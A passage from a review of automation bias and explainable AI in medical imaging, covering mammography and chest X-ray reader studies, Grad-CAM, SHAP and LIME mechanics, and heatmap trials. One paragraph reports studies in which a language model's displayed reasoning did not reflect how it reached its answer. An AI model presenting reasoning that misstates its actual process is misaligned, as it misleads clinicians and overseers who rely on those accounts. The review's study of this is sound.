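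Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested whether people rely less on software that only displays a message beside the image, since boxes draw the eye. In four experiments, 152 students each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, and the software flagged 20 of the 30. Overall, students missed more cancers when the software had not flagged them. The gap was larger when the software labelled unflagged images with words such as "Cancer Absent" than when it displayed nothing beside them. This matters for software that shows a score for every condition on its list, because a score of 0.08 for pneumomediastinum is also an explicit negative.

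One of the four experiments found the opposite, with more misses when the message said "Cancer Likely" than when there was no message. Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. None of the four had a condition without AI, so they can't separate the harm from a missing flag from the benefit of a correct one.

### Experienced readers and cancers the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with commercial software from Lunit. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. The software scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked any that reached 10. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the software got wrong, including 14 of the 40 cancers and 14 of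 the 20 healthy women.

When readers used the AI, their median sensitivity on the 14 cancers it missed fell from 71% to 39%, or from ten cancers to five or six.

The readers also moved their eyes less on these images, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. The researchers, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), interpret this as reduced search effort. But the fixation rate fell by only 6%, while the readers missed almost half of the cancers they had found before, so they probably looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them.

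False alarms seemed to do no harm. Among the healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Hall takes this as a sign that radiologists are reasonably sceptical of AI marks. Alternatively, the marks may have reassured them. AuntMinnie shows a healthy woman with three marks, two scoring 35 out of 100 and one 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, and only two did with it. If they took a score of 35 to mean cancer was unlikely, they were following the AI here too.

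*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) provides better evidence that clinicians can resist an AI's errors. In this study, a radiologist gave a second opinion after either an AI or a human. Among cases where the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had given that opinion. The AI raised more false alarms than the human readers, so this difference may mostly reflect how well radiologists reject false alarms.

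Taib and colleagues had no group that read the mammograms twice without AI, so a general drop in readers' willingness to recall women the second time could also explain the lower sensitivity and higher specificity. However, the readers' eye movements changed only on the cases that the AI got wrong, which is hard to explain by a general drop.

The mix of cases could have made the loss smaller than it would be in practice. Two-thirds of the women had cancer, which should have kept the readers alert. Of the 20 women the software cleared, 14 had cancer. In ordinary screening, nearly all the women the software clears are healthy, so readers have much better reason to trust it and may check less.

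*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) comes closer to testing rarity and AI together. The study used 758 mammograms from Swedish screening, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists read the mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with software from the same company. The researchers also had the original decisions from routine screening.

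| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Routine screening, where cancer is rare, without AI | 61% | 98% |
| Half of the women have cancer, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Half of the women have cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed. The software counted a score of 40 or more as positive, a threshold that earlier researchers had chosen to match the specificity of radiologists in routine screening. It therefore made the three radiologists more cautious about calling a case positive, closer to how they would read in routine screening. Developers who tune a model to agree with clinicians may build the low-prevalence effect into its threshold.

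The original readers were different people and could see earlier mammograms, so prevalence isn't the only difference between the first two rows. The study also didn't include radiologists using AI when cancer is rare, which is the combination that matters most to patients.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic can show what that combination might do. Let $s$ be the model's sensitivity for some condition. Suppose that clinicians find 80% of cases on their own and 95% of the cases that the model flags. On cases that the model misses, suppose that they lose the 32 points that Taib and colleagues measured and find only 48%. The share of cases they find with the model's help is then

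$$0.95\,s + 0.48\,(1-s)$$

If the model's sensitivity is 90%, clinicians who use it find 90% of cases, up from 80% without it. If its sensitivity is 40%, they find 67%, so patients would be better off if clinicians didn't use it. The break-even point is a sensitivity of about 68%. The chest X-ray models discussed earlier found between 13% and 73% of tail findings, depending on the dataset and threshold, so clinicians using them would find between 54% and 82%.

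A hospital could easily overlook the harm. Suppose that 99 of every 100 sick patients have common conditions and one has a rare condition, and that the model's sensitivity is 90% for the common conditions and 40% for the rare one. The share of all cases found would still rise from 80% to about 90%.

More generally, let $u$ be the clinicians' sensitivity without AI, $g$ their sensitivity on cases the model flags, and $d$ the amount they lose on cases it misses. The model helps only if

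$$s > \frac{d}{g-u+d}$$

The break-even point depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured for rare conditions.

| Assumption changed | Break-even model sensitivity |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Clinicians lose 10 points on missed cases, not 32 | 40% |
| Clinicians find 39% of missed cases, not 48% | 73% |
| Clinicians find 85% of flagged cases, not 95% | 86% |
| Clinicians find 70% of cases without AI, not 80% | 56% |

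The 32-point loss comes from ten readers and 14 cancers, and if the true loss is smaller, much weaker models would be worth using. The example also assumes that the cases the model misses are no harder for clinicians than any others, which is probably wrong because a faint sign is hard for both to detect. Taib and colleagues' readers found 71% of the missed cancers unaided and 39% with AI, and using that 39% in the example raises the break-even point to 73%. But if no clinician would have found a case unaided, the model's miss does not change the result.

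When a condition is rare, clinicians may find fewer than the assumed 95% of flagged cases, because those who learn that most flags are false may start to dismiss the true ones. The low-prevalence effect makes correct flags more useful if clinicians working alone would find only 70% of cases, as in the hospital that Evans and colleagues studied. But if rarity also makes people depend more on computer marks, as the letter experiment suggests, the loss on cases the model misses could exceed 32 points.

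According to AuntMinnie, Taib and colleagues want software companies to reduce missed cancers without adding marks, because readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. Lowering the threshold would add marks, so meeting their request requires a model that ranks patients better.

### When AI helps some patients more than others

A patient can also belong to a group that is underrepresented in both doctors' experience and models' training data. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed physicians photographs of skin diseases and asked for up to three possible diagnoses. The physicians then saw an AI's suggestion and could adopt it, add it to their list or ignore it. The main analysis covers 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians.

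Without AI, the primary care physicians' first diagnosis was right 13% of the time for the eight main diseases. Across all the images, they were 3 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. A model with 47% accuracy raised their accuracy on the main diseases to 22% but widened their gap between skin tones by 5 percentage points. The dermatologists' gap did not clearly change.

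The model was about equally accurate on all skin tones, so the wider gap must come from how the physicians used its suggestions. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, which makes it harder for them to judge a suggestion. The gap before physicians saw any AI output was also larger among those who mostly saw white patients, whose experience was imbalanced much as a training set can be.

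A second group of physicians saw suggestions from a version that the researchers had raised to 84% accuracy by replacing many of the model's wrong answers with right ones. Xu, Hu and colleagues, a team that includes Groh, report in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025) that this version narrowed the primary care physicians' gap. In their own experiment with 153 primary care physicians, an AI that was right about 79% of the time reduced the gap from 4.6 to 2.9 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still widen the gap between them if it isn't accurate enough.

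Wrong suggestions did little direct harm in Groh and colleagues' experiment. Physicians replaced a correct first diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of the cases where the AI was wrong. But those cases include ones where the first diagnosis was already wrong, and the primary care physicians had few correct diagnoses to lose. If 13% of their first diagnoses were correct, 2% of all cases would be about one in seven of those correct diagnoses.

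The AI also named a disease for every photograph, so the experiment could not produce the omission errors that Taib and colleagues found. The physicians learned the right diagnosis after each photograph, which let them see how often the AI was wrong. In practice, doctors who miss a rare disease may wait months for that feedback or never get it.

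## What explanations show and when they could expose an error

Doctors who seldom find out whether the AI was right need another way to tell its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. The usual proposal is to show them an explanation of each output. How much an explanation can reveal depends first on how the software produces it.

### How software produces an explanation

Many heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. An image network turns an X-ray into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each recording how strongly some visual pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM works out how much each feature map affects the score for a condition, then adds the maps together using those weights:

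$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of feature map $k$ at one position, $y^c$ is the score for condition $c$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. The derivative measures how much the score would rise if that value rose slightly. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the heatmap shows only evidence in favour of the condition. The software then stretches the result over the image. One network in a large test, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), produces a 10-by-10 grid from an X-ray 320 pixels wide, so its heatmaps can't show fine detail.

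Feature attributions divide an output among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Suppose a model gives the average patient a 10% risk of some disease. Knowing only this patient's glucose level would raise the estimate to 20%, knowing only her body mass index (BMI) would raise it to 14%, and knowing both raises it to 30%. Glucose adds 10 points when added first and 16 when added second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 13 points. BMI gets 7, and together they make up the 20-point rise. With thousands of pixels, there are far too many orders to try, so programs estimate the values from samples.

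LIME, a related method, hides random parts of the image, records how the network's score changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. This model only approximates the network. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Hildt, 2025) describes a study of three networks that graded Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, all with accuracies above 82%. LIME highlighted partly different brain areas for each. The networks may have used different areas, or LIME may have approximated some of the networks badly, and a doctor could not tell which from the maps.

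Other systems use the network to reduce each image to a list of numbers, then display the stored images whose lists are closest to the new image's, along with their confirmed diagnoses. Concept-based explanations use findings that doctors already have names for, such as an irregular border on a mole. In one design, the network first estimates these concepts and then calculates the diagnosis from them alone, so a dermatologist who disagrees about the border can correct the estimate and see whether the diagnosis changes.

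Written explanations usually come from a language model, and their connection to the diagnosis can be much looser. A heatmap is a calculation on the network that produced the score. For many networks the connection is exact: if $M_c$ is the Grad-CAM map before the negative values are removed, scaled so that its weights are those of the network's last layer, then

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = Z\,(z_c - b_c)$$

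where $z_c$ is the raw score and $b_c$ is a constant. The map spreads the score over the image. A language model that receives an X-ray and the label "pneumonia", by contrast, can compose a fluent justification whether or not the label is right, and without any access to the calculation behind it. Even when one model produces both the answer and the reasoning, the two can come apart. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite studies in which the displayed steps did not reflect how the model had reached its answer, and note that users may see only a summary by a smaller model.

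An explanation written after the diagnosis can still be useful. If it mentions a line of air along the left side of the heart, the radiologist can look for that line, regardless of how the explanation was produced.

### Right and wrong outputs must look different

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a clinician finds its explanations convincing in 80% of cases when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. The odds that an output is right start at 9 to 1. A convincing explanation multiplies them by 0.8/0.7, which gives a probability of 91%. An unconvincing one multiplies them by 0.2/0.3, which gives 86%, so the clinician learns almost nothing from either. If wrong outputs came with convincing explanations only 20% of the time, the probabilities would be 97% and 69%.

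| Out of 1,000 outputs | Convincing for 80% of right and 70% of wrong outputs | Convincing for 80% of right and 20% of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with a convincing explanation | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong, with a convincing explanation | 70 | 20 |
| Right, with an unconvincing explanation | 180 | 180 |
| Wrong, with an unconvincing explanation | 30 | 80 |

Most outputs with unconvincing explanations (right-hand column) are still correct. A clinician who rejected all of them would discard 180 correct outputs to avoid 80 wrong ones, so an unconvincing explanation is a reason to look again, not to overrule the AI. A convincing explanation (left-hand column) raises the probability that the output is right by only one percentage point, but if it makes the clinician feel nearly certain, she may stop checking.

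Explanations can also change how often people follow the AI without making them any better at spotting its mistakes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate the two effects with a method from signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of correct advice that people adopt when it contradicts their own first answer, and $F$ the share of wrong advice they adopt. With $z$ as the inverse of the normal distribution function,

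$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

A higher $d'$ means people are better at telling right advice from wrong. A lower $c$ means they accept more of both.

Across ten datasets, four of them medical, people adopted 34% of the correct advice that contradicted them and about 20% of the wrong advice. That gives a discrimination score ($d'$) of roughly 0.43 and a response criterion ($c$) of 0.63. If an explanation raised the two shares to 50% and 34%, $d'$ would barely change, at 0.41, but $c$ would fall to 0.21. People would follow far more wrong advice, yet their overall accuracy would rise by about 1.5 percentage points because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. A trial that reported only accuracy would make the explanation look successful, even though urging people to trust the AI more might have had the same effect. Berger and colleagues found no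 clear pattern in either measure in the four datasets that included explanations, only one of which was medical.

### Checking must be cheap

An explanation that reveals an error helps only if someone examines it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. They tested this on 731 online participants, most of whom had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so participants could see the mistake if they checked.

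The drawn route reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which took real effort to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Writing the same route out as directions, such as "left, up, right", did not help. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also made people more careful.

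These results show that overreliance isn't inevitable, but mazes are an unusually favourable case because a line drawn through a wall is an obvious error. A coloured patch on a scan gives a radiologist no equivalent sign that the AI is wrong.

The example of the AI that is right 90% of the time can show how cheap checking needs to be. Let $R$ be the cost of making the diagnosis afresh, $K$ the cost of checking the explanation and $E$ the harm from an error that nobody catches, and assume that a fresh diagnosis is always right. Accepting every output costs $0.1E$ on average, and redoing every diagnosis costs $R$. With the more revealing explanation, checking each one and redoing only the unconvincing cases costs

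$$K + 0.26R + 0.02E$$

This beats both alternatives only if $K$ is less than both $0.08E - 0.26R$ and $0.74R - 0.02E$. The limit on $K$ is highest when an error counts ten times as much as a fresh diagnosis, and even then checking must take less than 54% of the effort of redoing the work. For the less revealing explanation, the same calculation gives 9%. If rereading the X-ray takes a minute, checking that explanation is worthwhile only if it takes the clinician less than about five seconds.

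Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, judge an explanation mainly by whether it lets people verify the AI's answer. They list 29 results from experiments on people working with AI. In five, they judged that the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's confidence without an explanation worked too. The split is very neat, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies when the results were already public, so the results may have influenced the sorting. They also name medical applications among the tasks where explanations usually don't allow verification.

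That judgement about medicine may be too broad. In the reanalysis of unsolved genetic cases described earlier, finding the right variant among thousands was hard, but experts could check the AI's suggestion against published research much more easily.

### Tests of heatmaps

Researchers have mostly tested heatmaps for two other qualities, localisation and faithfulness. A heatmap is well localised if the colour falls where doctors see the disease, and faithful if it marks what the network actually used. A map can be faithful but badly localised, for instance when a network detects collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them and the colour lands on the drain.

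Early tests of saliency maps were discouraging. In *Sanity checks for saliency maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced networks' learned settings with random ones and found that some methods' maps barely changed, so those maps could hardly show what a network had learned. *Assessing the trustworthiness of saliency maps for localizing abnormalities in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) found that several methods failed tests, including those of localisation and repeatability. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) showed that heatmaps located findings less accurately than radiologists did.

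Faithfulness remains hard to measure. A common test blanks out the coloured regions and records how far the score falls, but the altered images are unlike any in the training set, which might itself lower the score. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compares seven methods on a network that reads breast MRI scans. Grad-CAM was one of the two strongest methods that draw a separate map for each possible diagnosis, but which of the two came first depended on the design of the test. Developers can also train a network to produce maps that match doctors' outlines. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns that such maps may look better without being more faithful to the network.

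Chapagai and colleagues tested directly whether heatmaps look different when the output is wrong. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then examined 303,768 decisions by each network at the NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the positive results were wrong, so the test included many errors.

Both networks passed the test with random settings, so their maps did depend on what they had learned, but localisation was still poor. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the better network's map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points other radiologists marked.

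To compare right and wrong positive results, Chapagai and colleagues calculated how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. For the better network, this measure separated right from wrong no better than guessing at the NIH (AUROC 0.48) and Stanford (0.49), but reached 0.62 in Hanoi. The distance between the model's score and its threshold did better at all three sites, with AUROCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence never clearly helped, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011. In Hanoi it made the detector worse, because the relationship between the heatmap and the errors was the reverse of that at the NIH, where the detector was set up. LIME and SHAP gave no better warning overall.

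This is strong evidence against using heatmaps as an automatic alarm, but weaker evidence about how a radiologist could use them. The measure only records whether the colour is on the chest. A map that colours a patch of clear lung therefore counts as plausible, although a radiologist might look at the patch, see nothing there and reject the result. Chapagai and colleagues did not test human readers, so evidence on that possibility has to come from the trials.

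### Conditions the software did not flag

In the hypothetical case of pneumomediastinum, the radiologist would see a heatmap for the enlarged heart but none for the air that the software missed. An explanation attached to positive results can expose a false positive, but it gives her no reason to suspect a missed finding.

Developers could add maps for the conditions that the software rejected. But with 30 conditions on the list, each X-ray would come with up to 30 maps, and Grad-CAM would still leave out the evidence against each condition. The more basic problem is that a claim that a condition is present can direct the reader to one place, while a claim that it is absent covers the whole image, and the reader may be able to verify it only by searching the image again. Fok and Weld point out that the mazes have the same asymmetry, since a route that crosses a wall is plainly wrong but doesn't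 prove that the maze has no legal route.

In Chapagai and colleagues' data, the maps for unflagged conditions did contain some information. When the better network missed a finding, its map was usually more concentrated on the chest than when the finding was truly absent. Used in reverse, this measure separated missed findings from correct negatives with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.78. The evidence for the missed findings fell just short of the threshold, and the score alone already identified most of them. A list of conditions that narrowly missed the threshold would therefore probably be more useful than more heatmaps. It might not help with the pneumomediastinum, whose score of 0.08 was well below the threshold of 0.20.

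### The argument over explanations

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the network but not which feature there mattered, so doctors have to guess, and they may assume it was the feature they would have used themselves. In a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor whole systems. Babic and colleagues raise a similar objection in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that they call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works.

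Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the objection applies mainly to images, because doctors can interpret a glucose level but not a single pixel. If an attribution shows that the model treated as harmless a laboratory result that worries the doctor, she has a specific reason to distrust the output. They accept that people misread explanations, but point out that people also misread p-values and that few scientists would abandon significance testing for that reason.

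Familiar inputs, such as those from patient records, make an explanation easier to read but don't ensure that it exposes errors. For example, the explanations for a diabetes model might list high glucose first for nearly every patient the model flags, including those it flags wrongly. Clinicians then couldn't use the list to identify the errors.

Selvaraju and colleagues provide some early evidence that explanations can help. Untrained people used their visualisations to tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both gave the same answers. But the participants were comparing two networks, which is closer to an audit than to deciding whether an answer about one patient is right.

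*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper whose many contributors include Ghassemi, objects to explaining opaque models afterwards. It argues that if an explanation matched a model completely, the model would no longer be opaque, so every explanation of an opaque model must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This overlooks explanations that are accurate but incomplete. The heatmaps of Chapagai and colleagues' better network followed from its scores by an exact formula, but they were still poor at exposing errors. Proving that an explanation is faithful would therefore not settle whether it helps doctors.

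Afroogh and colleagues prefer expert verification of AI outputs to explanations of them. Fok and Weld's position is close to this in practice. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to these decisions and would keep any explanation that makes verification easier. By that standard, a thin outline around a suspected streak of air in a chest X-ray is more useful than a coloured patch over the middle of the chest, because a radiologist can quickly see whether the air is there.

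## Trials of heatmaps and other visual explanations

Experiments with clinicians can show whether visual explanations help them catch errors, if the studies report results separately for correct and incorrect AI advice. Some of the best-known trials report results for only one of these.

### Models with a built-in bias

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested heatmaps on 457 hospital-based doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. They saw two cases without AI and six with it. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations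 with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a biased one, which followed a crude rule. Depending on the version, the biased model reported a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, of heart failure in anyone with a body mass index of 30 or more, or of COPD whenever the X-ray was blurred. The heatmaps partly revealed these rules. Under the age rule, for example, they highlighted areas of low bone density instead of the lungs.

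| Accuracy over the three diagnoses | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and heatmaps recovered about two of those points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps might have undone more than half of the harm or added slightly to it, but they are very unlikely to have undone all of it.

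The heatmaps made a similar difference with the standard model, 1.5 points, so there is no sign that they helped clinicians more when the AI was wrong. This is disappointing because heatmaps could expose these errors unusually easily. Highlighted bone is clearly the wrong place to look for pneumonia, but if a model misread a real shadow, the heatmap would highlight the shadow and seem reasonable. One likely reason is that clinicians didn't know what to look for, as two-thirds of them were unaware that patients' characteristics could bias an AI model. Few hospital doctors are radiologists, either, and a patch over the ribs on a coarse heatmap also covers the lung.

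The clinicians were also answering a survey, so their mistakes could not harm patients. In the maze experiments described earlier, people checked more carefully when a right answer was worth more. Doctors might therefore study a heatmap more closely on the ward, though they would have less time to do so.

### A trial in which heatmaps halved automation bias

The main opposing evidence comes from a cancer centre in Milan. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026), six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked alone first, then with AI, then with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The AI suggested a category on a scale like BI-RADS, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of its suggestions up or down by one category. A one-category change can matter a great deal, since category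 3 usually means a follow-up scan in a few months and category 4 a biopsy.

The radiologists sometimes saw the suggestion before deciding and sometimes only after their own first reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports how many altered suggestions misled them.

| Altered suggestions | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Shown before the radiologist decided | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
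| Shown after a first reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Sixty altered mammograms and six readers make 360 decisions per phase, 180 in each order, which matches the denominators. But 180 is too large a denominator for the bottom row, which counts correct first readings that the radiologists then abandoned, because some first readings were wrong. Working alone, the radiologists were right on 86.2% of the unaltered mammograms. If they did as well on the altered ones, about 155 of the 180 first readings were correct, and they abandoned 39% of those with AI alone and 20% with heatmaps. The top row overstates the effect of the altered category, because radiologists often differ by one category and some of the 65 would have chosen the altered one without seeing it.

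Neither correction removes the difference between the phases. The statistical model is more puzzling. Pesapane and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 for the top row, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.71. The raw counts give

$$\frac{32/148}{65/115} \approx 0.38$$

with an interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.62. Adjusting for differences between readers and between cases normally moves an odds ratio away from 1, and here it moved closer. The adjusted interval is also too narrow for 360 decisions. It is about as wide as one would expect from four times that number, so the model may have included the unaltered mammograms as well. In that case 0.56 would not measure resistance to wrong advice alone. The raw counts are easier to interpret, and they show a larger effect.

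The order of the phases is a more serious weakness. Every radiologist saw the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice, the second time with AI suggestions, nearly a third of which were wrong. Although a month is long enough to forget most of the images, radiologists would still remember that the AI makes mistakes. Those who learned this in the second phase would have followed fewer wrong suggestions in the third even without heatmaps. Giving half of the radiologists the heatmaps in the second phase would have separated the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of experience with the AI.

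The heatmaps may also have revealed the right answer. If the network put a mass in category 4 and the researchers changed the displayed category to 3 without changing the heatmap, the radiologist would have seen the words for a probably harmless finding beside a bright patch on the mass. That mismatch would be a good reason to distrust the suggestion, but it would exist only because the researchers had altered the output. When a network itself underrates a mass, the same calculation produces both the score and the map, so they will usually agree. AuntMinnieEurope's account does not mention whether the researchers recalculated the maps. In the chest X-ray tests by Chapagai and colleagues, where the errors were the networks' own, heatmaps barely distinguished right outputs from wrong ones. It would be surprising if the same method exposed half of the errors in mammograms without a mismatch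 of this kind.

Two radiologists at each level of experience is a very small sample. The least experienced pair followed 25 of 60 altered suggestions before the heatmaps and 12 of 60 with them. The most experienced pair went from 18 to about 10, so the drop amounts to about eight decisions by two people.

Still, the reduction was large, appeared whether the advice came before or after the first reading, and went in the same direction at every level of experience. The radiologists were not simply rejecting all the AI's advice, since their accuracy on the unaltered mammograms was 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. We would need their accuracy on those mammograms with AI alone to know whether they had become better at telling right advice from wrong or only more sceptical, but AuntMinnieEurope compares the 90.1% only with unaided reading. Pesapane and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration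 that the bias exists and can change, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in screening.

### Heatmaps on a network's own mistakes

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, avoided the problem of altered outputs by choosing a network that performed badly. It had done well on images from the collection it was trained on, but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations of arms and hands from an Australian hospital. Forty qualified radiographers (the professionals who take X-rays) and 54 students each judged three examinations. For every image, they said whether it showed a fracture or other abnormality, then saw the network's heatmap and answered again. At the end of each examination, they saw the network's diagnosis and its percentage confidence, and answered once more.

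| Accuracy | Before any AI | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, students | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| AI right, radiographers | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| AI wrong, radiographers | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Accuracy in the bottom two rows fell in the second column, by 6 points among students and 3 among radiographers, whereas it would have risen if the heatmaps had exposed the network's mistakes. With nine examinations, these falls could be due to chance. The clearest effect was on examinations that did show an abnormality, where average accuracy dropped from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap (p = 0.015), then rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis. Participants seem to have dismissed fractures they had first identified when the heatmap highlighted other areas.

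The first two columns can be compared fairly because the same person judged the same image moments apart. The last column is harder to interpret. Participants gave their first two answers about single images, but Rainey and colleagues scored those answers against the diagnosis for the whole examination. A fracture may be visible from only one angle, so someone who correctly saw nothing in the other view would have been marked wrong. This, and the fact that many participants looked at the X-rays on their phones, may explain why accuracy was close to 50% at the start. By the last question they had seen every view, which could have raised their scores even if the AI hadn't helped.

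The heatmap also came before the diagnosis, so participants had to guess what the colour meant. A bright patch over the wrist might mark a suspected fracture or the area the network had relied on to call the bone normal. Commercial software would show the heatmap and diagnosis together. The trial is therefore good evidence that a heatmap alone is a poor guide, but weaker evidence about heatmaps shown with a diagnosis. The heatmaps did influence participants, since students reported changing their minds after 23.5% of them and radiographers after 14.3%.

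### Marks that show where the disease is

Some trials used simpler marks to point to the suspected disease and had better results, at least when the AI was right. In a 2023 experiment, a team led by the psychologist Susanne Gaube showed chest X-rays and advice to radiologists and to doctors in internal and emergency medicine. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, the non-radiologists diagnosed the X-rays significantly better when the advice came with marks on the image, while radiologists improved only slightly. But all the advice was correct, so simply following it more often would have raised their scores.

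The team's next trial included wrong AI advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 participants looked for bleeding in the brain on 50 head CT scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with a prediction alone, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The order was random, which removes the main weakness of the Milan trial. The Lancet Digital Health published the results in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less specialized doctors and trainees, and that the AI was right in 80% of cases.

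Annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice, especially on difficult scans that did show bleeding. Compared with unaided reading, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a clinician who is right 75% of the time alone, that would mean about 85%. Some of this improvement may come from the prediction itself rather than the annotations. The annotations do not seem to have slowed participants, who read annotated scans about two seconds faster than unaided ones, a difference that may be due to chance.

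Gaube and colleagues conclude that underreliance did more harm than overreliance. This depends partly on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right in 40 cases and wrong in 10, a clinician who rejects a tenth of the right advice and follows four-tenths of the wrong advice makes four errors of each kind. In 50 cases of a condition that the AI gets wrong half the time, the same rates would produce two and a half errors from underreliance and ten from overreliance. The abstract mentions no reduction in overreliance from the annotations, so the trial supports them mainly as a way to get clinicians to use good advice.

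In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians, some of them radiologists, simulated AI advice on chest X-rays with one of two types of visual explanation, assigned at random. A local explanation marked the relevant part of the patient's own X-ray, while a global explanation compared that X-ray with an example of the suspected disease from another patient.

| Physicians' accuracy | Marked region | Example image |
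|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

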